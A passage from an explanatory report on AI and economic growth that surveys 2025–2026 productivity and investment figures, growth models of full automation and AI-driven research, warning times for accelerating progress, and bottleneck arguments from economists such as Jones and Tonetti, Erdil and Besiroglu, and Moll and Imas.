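| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
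| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; two measures of capital's role in supply chains |

Six of the 12 indicators count as mild or strong, more than the two or three expected by chance, although many of the indicators are related. The method also treats the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and both strong indicators have just kept rising as they did before. The indicators that measure growth itself are all neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

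### Productivity and investment in 2026

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, according to an estimate in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly. That is faster than in the 2010s but slightly below the long-run average of about 2%. Economists disagree about how much of the 2025 growth came from AI.

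*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small. It attributes the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics instead sees a large contribution from AI, because output in information and communication industries rose in late 2025 while employment there fell (Fortune, 2026).

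These views are easier to reconcile if the gains are large but concentrated. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that software producers make up about 6% of the US economy outside farming but account for over 40% of the acceleration in TFP growth since 2017. This acceleration began years before firms could use today's AI, which supports the Federal Reserve economists' view of the timing. The draft also shows that economists could miss some effects of AI, because national accounts usually record AI rented through the cloud as an everyday expense instead of investment. This makes AI capital outside the technology industry look smaller than it is.

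Investment has changed much more than productivity. The five largest data-centre builders spent roughly $380 billion in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper with forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Computing capacity grows faster than spending because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Total spending on the AI buildout could reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

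Yet *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. This is an increase in the level of GDP, not in its annual growth rate. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, so much of the spending raises output in other countries. Higher interest rates also discourage other investment, such as housing. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom doubles the estimate to about 0.6%.

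Furman had earlier calculated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure is the increase in this spending as a share of the increase in GDP, whereas the 0.3% comes from comparing the actual economy with a simulated one that had no data-centre boom.

Neither figure measures what AI systems produce once they are running. Building data centres raises demand while it lasts, as building hotels would. In the growth models, machines raise output, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines, without needing more workers. AI investment would work this way only if data centres earned enough to pay for more data centres. At present the money comes largely from the builders' other businesses, from lenders and from investors who expect profits later. The spending is evidence of what these funders expect, but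 it doesn't show that they are right.

People also remain essential to making the machines. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculates the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counting all its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines were reproducing themselves without paid human work. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

AI investment can outpace the rest of the economy for only a few years unless AI makes output grow much faster too. If spending doubled every year from $755 billion in 2026, it would exceed total US output by about 2032.

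### How much warning the statistics would give

Current data are fairly strong evidence against explosive growth within the next few years, at least if growth would rise gradually, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. The growth rate has to double four times to go from 2% to 32%. To reach 32% by 2100, the rise could begin as late as 2080 if each doubling took five years, or 2060 if each took ten. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100.

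The early stages might also be hard to notice. Since 1950, US output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of all years, so one or two such years are weak evidence of an acceleration. A very large change can also look modest in annual figures. Moll and Imas calculate that growth of 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years.

A fast-growing sector could give even less warning. Suppose AI production that runs without human labour makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.2 in the second, which economists could easily miss. By the fifth year it adds 1.6 points, almost doubling a growth rate of 2%. If nothing slows it down, AI production is as large as the whole original economy after ten years. Clear evidence would appear in national statistics only about five years before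 AI dominated output.

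## What growth theory predicts if AI replaces human labour

When fertility fell, higher output stopped producing more people, which removed one of the causes of accelerating growth. AI could restore that cause if machines can do everything that human workers do and factories can build more of these machines, because the supply of labour would then grow with output again. Most growth models predict much faster growth in that case, but they differ on how much human work machines must take over first.

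### From human workers to machines

In the standard production function,

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

extra capital K adds less and less to output when the number of workers L is fixed. Now suppose that an AI worker can do any job a person can and costs c dollars to build. L becomes the number of human and AI workers together. As people keep building AI workers, the human part of the total becomes too small to matter.

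Let Z be the value of all machines, including the AI workers. Output is highest when ordinary capital makes up a share a of this value and AI workers make up the rest, so that K = a·Z and L = (1−a)·Z/c. Substituting these into the production function gives

Y = A·(a·Z)^a·((1−a)·Z/c)^(1−a) = q·A·Z

where q combines all the constants. The exponents on Z add up to 1, so doubling the machines doubles output. Diminishing returns to capital have vanished, because every new factory can now come with its own staff.

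If people invest a share s of output and machines never wear out, Z grows at a rate of s·q·A. With technology fixed, this rate is constant, so growth is exponential and the scale effect is zero, though growth could be very fast.

Technology need not stay fixed, because AI workers can also do research. Suppose a constant share of the machines does so. In the research equation used for Kremer's model, let β stand for 1−φ, so that a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Then

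growth rate of technology = k·Z^λ/A^β

where k is a constant. Steady growth is now impossible. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if Z also grows at a constant rate, but Z grows at s·q·A, which rises whenever technology improves. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, however quickly ideas get harder to find. This is the old loop between population and ideas, with machines in place of people.

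### How cheap an AI worker would have to be

Even with technology fixed, growth could be 3% or 30% depending on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out the cost that would produce explosive growth in an economy like that of the United States, with $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and a labour exponent of 0.7. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

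c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The estimate of c is based on the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the time of the estimate, a dollar's worth of AI hardware did about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so enough hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000. At that price, growth exceeds 30% if people invest at least 20% of output. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and China, Japan and Singapore have saved considerably more.

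The condition can be turned into a rough formula for growth at any cost:

growth = 30% × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

If people invest 20% of output, growth is 30% when an AI worker costs $15,000, 6% when it costs $150,000 and 1.2% when it costs $1.5 million. Growth therefore depends heavily on the price of AI labour, and nobody knows what that price will be once AI can do every job.

The $15,000 estimate could easily be too low. It assumes that AI software will use computation as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the robot bodies that physical work would require. The calculation also assumes that machines lose much less than 30% of their value each year. If AI hardware lost 20% a year and other capital lost 5%, growth would be about 15% instead of 30%.

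But Erdil and Besiroglu also held hardware prices constant. Computing power per dollar has risen by about 50% a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). If the whole cost of an AI worker fell that quickly, it would drop from $150,000 to $15,000 in less than six years, and growth would rise from 6% to 30% a year without any other technological progress. A 2001 model by Robin Hanson relies on the same effect. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, growth starts at 4.3% a year and rises to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40% a year.

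### A path to 30% growth

With research added to the model, growth could reach 30% even if AI workers stayed expensive. For example, if an AI worker costs $150,000 and the investment rate is 20%, the stock of machines grows by 6% a year at first. For research, this example uses λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the values that fit US data since 1930.

Call the growth rate of machines u and the growth rate of technology p. Since u is proportional to A, it rises at the rate p. The research equation implies that p rises at the rate u − 3.1p. The two growth rates rise in step when these are equal, which means that u = 4.1p, and the economy moves towards this ratio from any starting point. Output growth is u + p, or 5.1p, and it too rises at the rate p. If G is output growth, then

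dG/dt = G²/5.1

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1/5.1, or about 0.2. The time for the growth rate to rise from G₀ to G₁ is 5.1 × (1/G₀ − 1/G₁).

| Years after AI workers come to dominate the workforce | Technology growth per year | Output growth per year | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 1 |
| 17 | 2.0% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 43 | 3.9% | 20% | 150 |
| 51 | 5.9% | 30% | 1,200 |
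| 68 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Growth takes 51 years to reach 30% on this path, and by then output has risen 1,200-fold. The feedback through general technology is slow because ideas get harder to find so quickly. The slow pace also leaves plenty of time for any fixed resource to become scarce. Anyone who expects explosive growth soon after full automation is therefore relying mainly on AI workers being cheap, or quickly becoming cheap.

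Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument for explosive growth is that it doesn't require the exponent on machines to be exactly 1. Suppose output is A·Z^b, with b below 1 because land or some other input is fixed. Growth still accelerates if

b + λ/β > 1

In the US data, λ/β is about 0.32, so the threshold for b is about 0.68. If natural resources account for 10% of output, b is 0.9, well above that threshold. This is the same test as for Roodman's four-input economy, but with machines doing the work of people.

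Their second argument, based on the cost of an AI worker, doesn't need technology to improve at all. The third doesn't even need growth to last. If automation raised output tenfold in less than nine years, growth would average 30% a year over that time, even if it then returned to normal. (They count growth as explosive only if world output is more than 30% above its highest previous level, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't qualify.)

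Erdil and Besiroglu support the increasing-returns argument by pointing out that the same models can explain both the long acceleration of growth and its end. This is useful, but the evidence for the long acceleration is poor. They also give some weight to the view that institutions matter more for growth than the number of workers does. If so, billions of AI workers might add much less than the equations imply. These doubts about history do less to weaken the argument from cheap AI workers, which requires only machines that can do people's jobs.

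### How much work machines must take over

Full automation is the simplest assumption, but some models need less. William Nordhaus's model of information technology requires only an elasticity of substitution above 1 between machines and workers. To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose machines and workers contribute equally at first and the number of workers never changes. Output then rises as follows:

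| Machines (start = 1) | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if it is 1 | Output if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, because the number of workers limits it. With an elasticity of 2, output per machine falls at first but never drops below a quarter of its original level, so investment can keep the economy growing forever without more workers. The growth rate can keep rising, as in Nordhaus's model, only if machines also become more productive.

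At an elasticity of exactly 1, the borderline case, whether growth accelerates depends on the share of labour's contribution that machines take over. Suppose capital's exponent is 0.3 and labour's is 0.7, and AI workers can do a share x of the labour. The exponents on machines then add up to 0.3 + 0.7x. If AI does all research, the condition b + λ/β > 1 requires x to be above about 54%. If AI does the same share of research as of other work, x must be above about two thirds. Acceleration could therefore start before machines do everything, though it would be slow near these thresholds.

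In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines take over one task after another. If tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, the remaining human tasks hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu note that this can keep growth modest even when automation is nearly complete.

Growth can still be fast if automation continues. When the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines are abundant, output is proportional to 1/(1−x)², where x is now the share of tasks that machines do. Halving the tasks that remain quadruples output, because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, output would grow by about 11% a year. For 30% growth, they would have to take over about 12% each year. A pause in automation would end this growth even if machines already did 99% of tasks.

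These models disagree more about how close the economy must get to full automation for growth to speed up than about what full automation would do. Trammell and Korinek, who review the literature, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, since machines could then make more machines. They are less certain that automating only research would do the same.

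### When AI does AI research

AI research might be automated long before the rest of the economy, since it is mostly digital and its results are often easy to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on the share of its research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

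To model full automation, Ord starts with the usual research equation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and δ is research productivity. L is the research workforce. If that workforce consists entirely of AI, its size is computing power C multiplied by efficiency:

L = C·A

Substituting this for L gives

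dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth is therefore hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β, which means that better software expands the AI workforce enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of further improvements. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Economists often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Even with r below 1, automation could make progress fast if computing power kept growing. Efficiency would eventually grow r/(1−r) times as fast as computing power, which means equally fast if r were 0.5 and four times as fast if r were 0.8.

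Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, as Chan and colleagues report. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17 months, after which software is 512 times as efficient and progress is about 11 times as fast.

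A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio of λ to β (r) determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Halving both leaves r unchanged but increases the time needed for a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32.

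One estimate of r has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values at which progress fades. The equation also treats computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, but researchers need it for experiments too. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI models. They don't think current data can show whether they do.

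Ord also points out that the equation may underestimate what is possible. It describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, so it leaves out any gains from AI becoming more intelligent.

### Several loops at once

Better AI could also design better chips, and a richer economy could build more of them. The research organisation Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

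The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, while higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

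A simplified two-sector example shows why. If the number of chips is fixed, the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Each of these rises roughly as research effort to the power of its own r, so the AI workforce rises roughly as effort to the power of the sum of the two r values. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips, the two loops can sustain acceleration only together, because each value is below 1 but their sum is 1.1.

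The chip industry's record suggests that its r has been much higher. The number of researchers needed to double the transistors on a chip rose 18-fold over roughly 20 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 16% more researchers than the one before. That implies an r of nearly 5 if λ is 1. If AI did just 5% of chip research, that sector would contribute about 0.25 to the sum, and software would need an r of only about 0.75 to bring the sum to 1.

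This helps explain a result from Davidson and colleagues. In a simple simulation they calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances quickly enough.

The six-year figure follows from the equations, and the high returns to chip research come from decades when engineers could keep making transistors smaller. A continuous growth equation also lets every improvement take effect at once, but chips take years to design and manufacture, and a new design cannot enlarge the AI workforce until factories have made the chips.

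### The time each improvement takes

Ord bases an objection to predictions of a singularity on this delay, which he calls the generation time: how long an improved AI system takes to help produce the next improvement. A singularity would require generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, because a feedback loop with a minimum delay cannot reach one.

In an example from Ray Solomonoff, who modelled AI-driven progress in 1985, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The AI systems doing the research run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These doubling times add up to four years, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

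Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but every later one takes three months, so growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. Computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five.

Ord thinks it very likely that there is a minimum generation time, meaning a limit on how short each round of improvement can get. Small changes to the software around an AI model can take seconds, but their benefits would probably run out unless the model itself improved. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over research, become fast exponential growth once rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off at some technical limit.

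Developers might get around slow training by continuing to improve a model after its initial training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues mention both, but say it is unclear how far they can go. Ord credits Eth and Davidson with the earlier idea of AI that repeatedly shortens its own training, and notes that they don't expect the improvements to continue forever. None of this is a reason to expect generation times to reach zero.

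Ord's mathematical argument is convincing, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. When they change the equation so that a better AI system joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay, however short, the singularity disappears.

It still doesn't remove the acceleration. With a three-month delay and the same values of λ and β as before, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that was 100 times as efficient as at the start would be 10,000 times as efficient 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as efficient 6.4 months after that.

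The objection therefore matters much more for claims about infinite progress than for claims about very fast progress. Ord agrees that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of AI research into each year.

### How early acceleration could be detected

Accelerating progress can look much like steady exponential progress at first. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could tell them apart if improvements arrive at random. In their model, each new idea multiplies AI capability by a fixed amount. The average gap between ideas stays the same under steady progress but shrinks by a fixed percentage with each idea under acceleration. The shrinking gaps add up to a finite length of time, so capability grows without limit before a finite date, which is called a singularity.

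The observer records the gaps and, after a certain number of ideas, decides whether progress is steady or accelerating. Li and colleagues calculated how many ideas the observer needs to have at most a 5% chance of error in either case. They started from the same rate of progress as in the 17-month calculation above, one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain in capability from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Time left before the singularity (5–95% range) |
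|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

An observer gets much more warning if progress comes from many small ideas. Each gap between ideas is then only 0.4% shorter than the last, but the observer sees 130 gaps within seven months. Doubling the number of gaps gives about eight times as much evidence, because the later gaps also differ more from what steady progress would produce. If each idea instead doubles capability, progress is already about 11 times as fast by the time the observer can be confident that it is accelerating.

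If each idea doubles capability, the typical error in predicting the time left before a singularity is 37% of the average time left, whether two years or two weeks remain. At the starting point, capability takes 4.5 months to double and the average wait for a singularity is 19 months, with a 5–95% range of 10 to 32 months. A safety measure that takes a year to prepare would have a 95% chance of being ready in time only if work on it began while capability still took at least 5.6 months to double. If work began at the starting point, the chance would be below 95%.

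The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume that whoever runs the test sees every idea arrive and knows both the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Actual observers see papers and new AI models, some of which contain many ideas and others almost none. If they don't know the original pace, they may need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. The growth model also makes progress accelerate from the first observation, so it doesn't cover the harder problem of spotting when acceleration begins.

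The figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Li and colleagues leave out limits on computing power and data, and nobody has measured the size of an "idea". The test also can't show that a singularity is coming. Ord explains that this depends on how progress responds to capability at every future level, which past progress can't show. For example, if monthly growth in AI capability rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, progress would be accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never lead to a singularity.

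### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

None of these warning times refers to the economy, because A in the AI-research equation measures the efficiency of software. A large rise in A may do little for gross world product. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, while US economic growth has stayed near 2%.

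Automating research would probably affect output in the wider economy, but the effect might not last. Suppose AI provided the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers in every field, and their number then stayed constant. If ideas got harder to find at the US rate and technology had been growing at 1% a year, technology would triple in the first year. Its growth rate would fall to 31% by the end of that year and to about 3% after ten years. The burst of growth would be temporary unless higher output kept adding to the research workforce.

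The size of that burst is hard to believe, because the equation models research as thinking alone. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI far more capable than people might not greatly speed up technological progress, since scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need new supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators would take time to approve products. This supports Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own.

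Progress in AI software would have a more lasting effect on growth if it made AI workers cheap enough to replace people throughout production. Suppose the computing hardware for one AI worker cost $1.5 million. Software 512 times as efficient would cut this to about $3,000, well below the $15,000 at which Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 30% growth. But if each worker also needed a robot body costing $150,000, growth would stay near 6% however efficient the software became.

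## Tasks and limits that could hold growth down

Several economists doubt that AI will soon cause explosive growth, even though they expect it to become extremely capable. They think output would then be limited by whatever AI had not improved, such as work that only people can do or power stations that take years to build. Expensive robot bodies are another such bottleneck, because production requires them and better software doesn't make them cheaper.

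### When the slowest tasks set the pace

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, tasks complement each other, much as a builder with unlimited free bricks still needs bricklayers. The model draws on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that are hard to improve take up a larger share.

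If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the quantity of each task. Suppose every task starts at 1. Machines then take over half of the tasks and double their quantity every year, while the other half stay at 1.

| Year | Quantity of each automated task | Output | Growth over the year | Automated tasks' share of spending |
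|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |

Each doubling adds less than the one before, because people spend a shrinking share of their money on the automated tasks. Even if these tasks became free and unlimited, output would only double. More generally, if machines do a share x of all tasks for free and the other tasks stay unchanged, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−x).

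| Tasks automated | Largest possible rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |

Both camps can therefore cite the same model while disagreeing about how many tasks machines will take over and how quickly. If AI takes over half of all tasks in a decade, the model predicts growth of 7% a year, which then stops. At 99% of tasks, it predicts 58% a year.

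In the model, growth can also stay slow for a long time and then explode. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output grows by 1% in the first year and by 2% a year when people still do half the tasks. Growth is 11% in the year when the remaining share falls from 10% to 9%, and 33% when it falls from 4% to 3%. Automating the last few tasks raises growth the most because by then those tasks are limiting total output.

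These figures assume that people whose tasks are automated do no other useful work. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the factor by which output rises is squared, so automating 90% of tasks could raise output 100-fold instead of tenfold. Growth of 30% a year for ten years means a 13.8-fold rise in output. That would require automating 93% of tasks if the displaced workers stayed idle, but only 73% if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

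The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters as much as the movement of workers. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises output only 2.7-fold when workers don't move to the remaining tasks, and 27-fold when they do. Erdil and Besiroglu use US estimates that range from 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so the elasticity between tasks could be lower than these estimates.

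"Free" is also an exaggeration. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US workforce. Automation on the scale shown in the table would need far more chips, as well as AI that could do the work.

### A projection from past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the history of US automation to estimate how strongly such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, will restrain growth. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They also asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the past century. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

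From these shares and official statistics, they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the subsequent growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results are sensitive to it. If automation proceeded at only half the rate taken from ChatGPT, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

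They begin with extreme examples. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Free and unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would add 18%. That figure seems very low, partly because it assumes that displaced office workers contribute nothing elsewhere. If those workers could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the gain would be about 78%.

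To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research makes further automation possible. They simulate two paths. On the first, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

On the second path, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% before then. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a newer version of this path in which growth reaches 13%. The dates in the March simulation are probably too early, because it starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice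 the actual rate.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. On the slower path, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so growth data would do little to show which one was coming.

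In between is a case where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth in income per person is then

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between automation and research. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, their value for the slower path, growth very gradually approaches 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.9 it would approach 9%, and with 1 or more it would explode. Even the cautious projection is therefore close to the dividing line. In this model, weak links delay explosive growth by decades, but they prevent it only if some essential work can never be automated.

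In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to spend several more decades doing jobs such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor instead predicts robots with general human abilities by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of AI's recent progress, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

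The point about the data is fair, but the argument about the elasticity is too strong. If energy replaced human labour as the scarce input, output would still depend on how well other inputs could substitute for energy. Robots would remove the bottleneck only if people or machines could expand whatever became scarce next. The 2030 date also depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones.

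The historical record seems to support Jones and Tonetti. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of US income is still only about 3% to 4.5%, and growth has stayed near 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that most new technologies don't speed up growth, but think AI could be an exception because it could replace labour, the one major input that people can't produce by investing. They consider it "very unlikely" that whatever kept past inventions from accelerating growth would also keep AI that could do people's jobs from doing so. Their reply works for AI that can do nearly everything, but computers are still a good comparison for AI that automates only some tasks.

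### The next fifteen years

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Growth of 10% a year would make people more than four times as rich in 15 years, and they think most people would find this implausible if they considered the level of income before the growth rate.

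They agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from ordinary-looking assumptions, but argue that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Firms must be willing to invest and must find buyers for the extra output. AI must also speed up research, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain.

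The spending condition comes from the bottleneck model, in which a sector that doubles its output every year adds little to growth once it accounts for only 1% of spending. The research condition isn't strictly necessary, since sufficiently cheap AI workers could produce 30% growth without new technology. But they would still have to be able to do nearly every job, and it is hard to see how that could happen across a whole economy within a few years.

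Moll has also bet on this view, on terms described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that it will. Those stakes are fair if the chance of such a year is 20%, so Moll's side presumably thinks it is lower.

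Gradual automation could keep growth below 30% a year for much longer than 15 years. Suppose full automation would eventually raise output 10,000-fold. Output would grow 12% a year if that increase were spread evenly over 80 years, and 30% a year if it were spread over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition from AI's first noticeable economic effects to full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years, because computing power and software improve so quickly. Slow progress on general-purpose robots is the most plausible cause of a longer delay.

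They judge it "unlikely" that slow automation blocks explosive growth. Even a slow transition might end with a burst of 30% growth, since automating the last tasks adds the most to output. However, this assumes that machines eventually take over those tasks.

### Machines, land and energy

Even if AI could do every job, people would still have to pay for the machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20% of output and that capital is worth two and a half years of output, so investment adds 8% to the capital stock each year. They also assume that capital loses 5% of its value each year, which leaves net growth of 3%.

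For capital to grow by 30% a year, annual investment would have to equal 35% of the existing stock, including 5% to replace what wears out. At today's investment rate, each dollar of capital would need to produce $1.75 of output a year, up from 40 cents now. If people invested 40% of output, each dollar would need to produce about 88 cents. A $15,000 AI worker that did an average American's job could easily exceed either figure, but houses, roads and power lines can't, and a much larger economy would presumably need more of them.

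Building them also takes time. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by around 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that 30% is only twice that best rate, and that AI could help with the construction. In their model, growth is only slightly lower if AI workers take a few years to be ready after the investment is made. But China was building types of factory and power station that other countries had already developed, and an economy may not be able to build an entirely new kind of industry as fast.

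Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk from unforeseen bottlenecks. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming economies, and one major bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of a second one before growth speeds up another tenfold. But a single event is very weak evidence, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual chance considerably lower. They judge it "unlikely" that scarce capital, land or energy would block explosive growth. Slow construction could still delay it for years, or prevent it altogether if buildings and equipment remained expensive.

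Land and energy are more likely to end rapid growth than to stop it from starting. Towns and cities occupy about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If each dollar of output still took as much land and energy as it does today, growth of 30% a year would reach the land limit after 16 years and the energy limit after 26.

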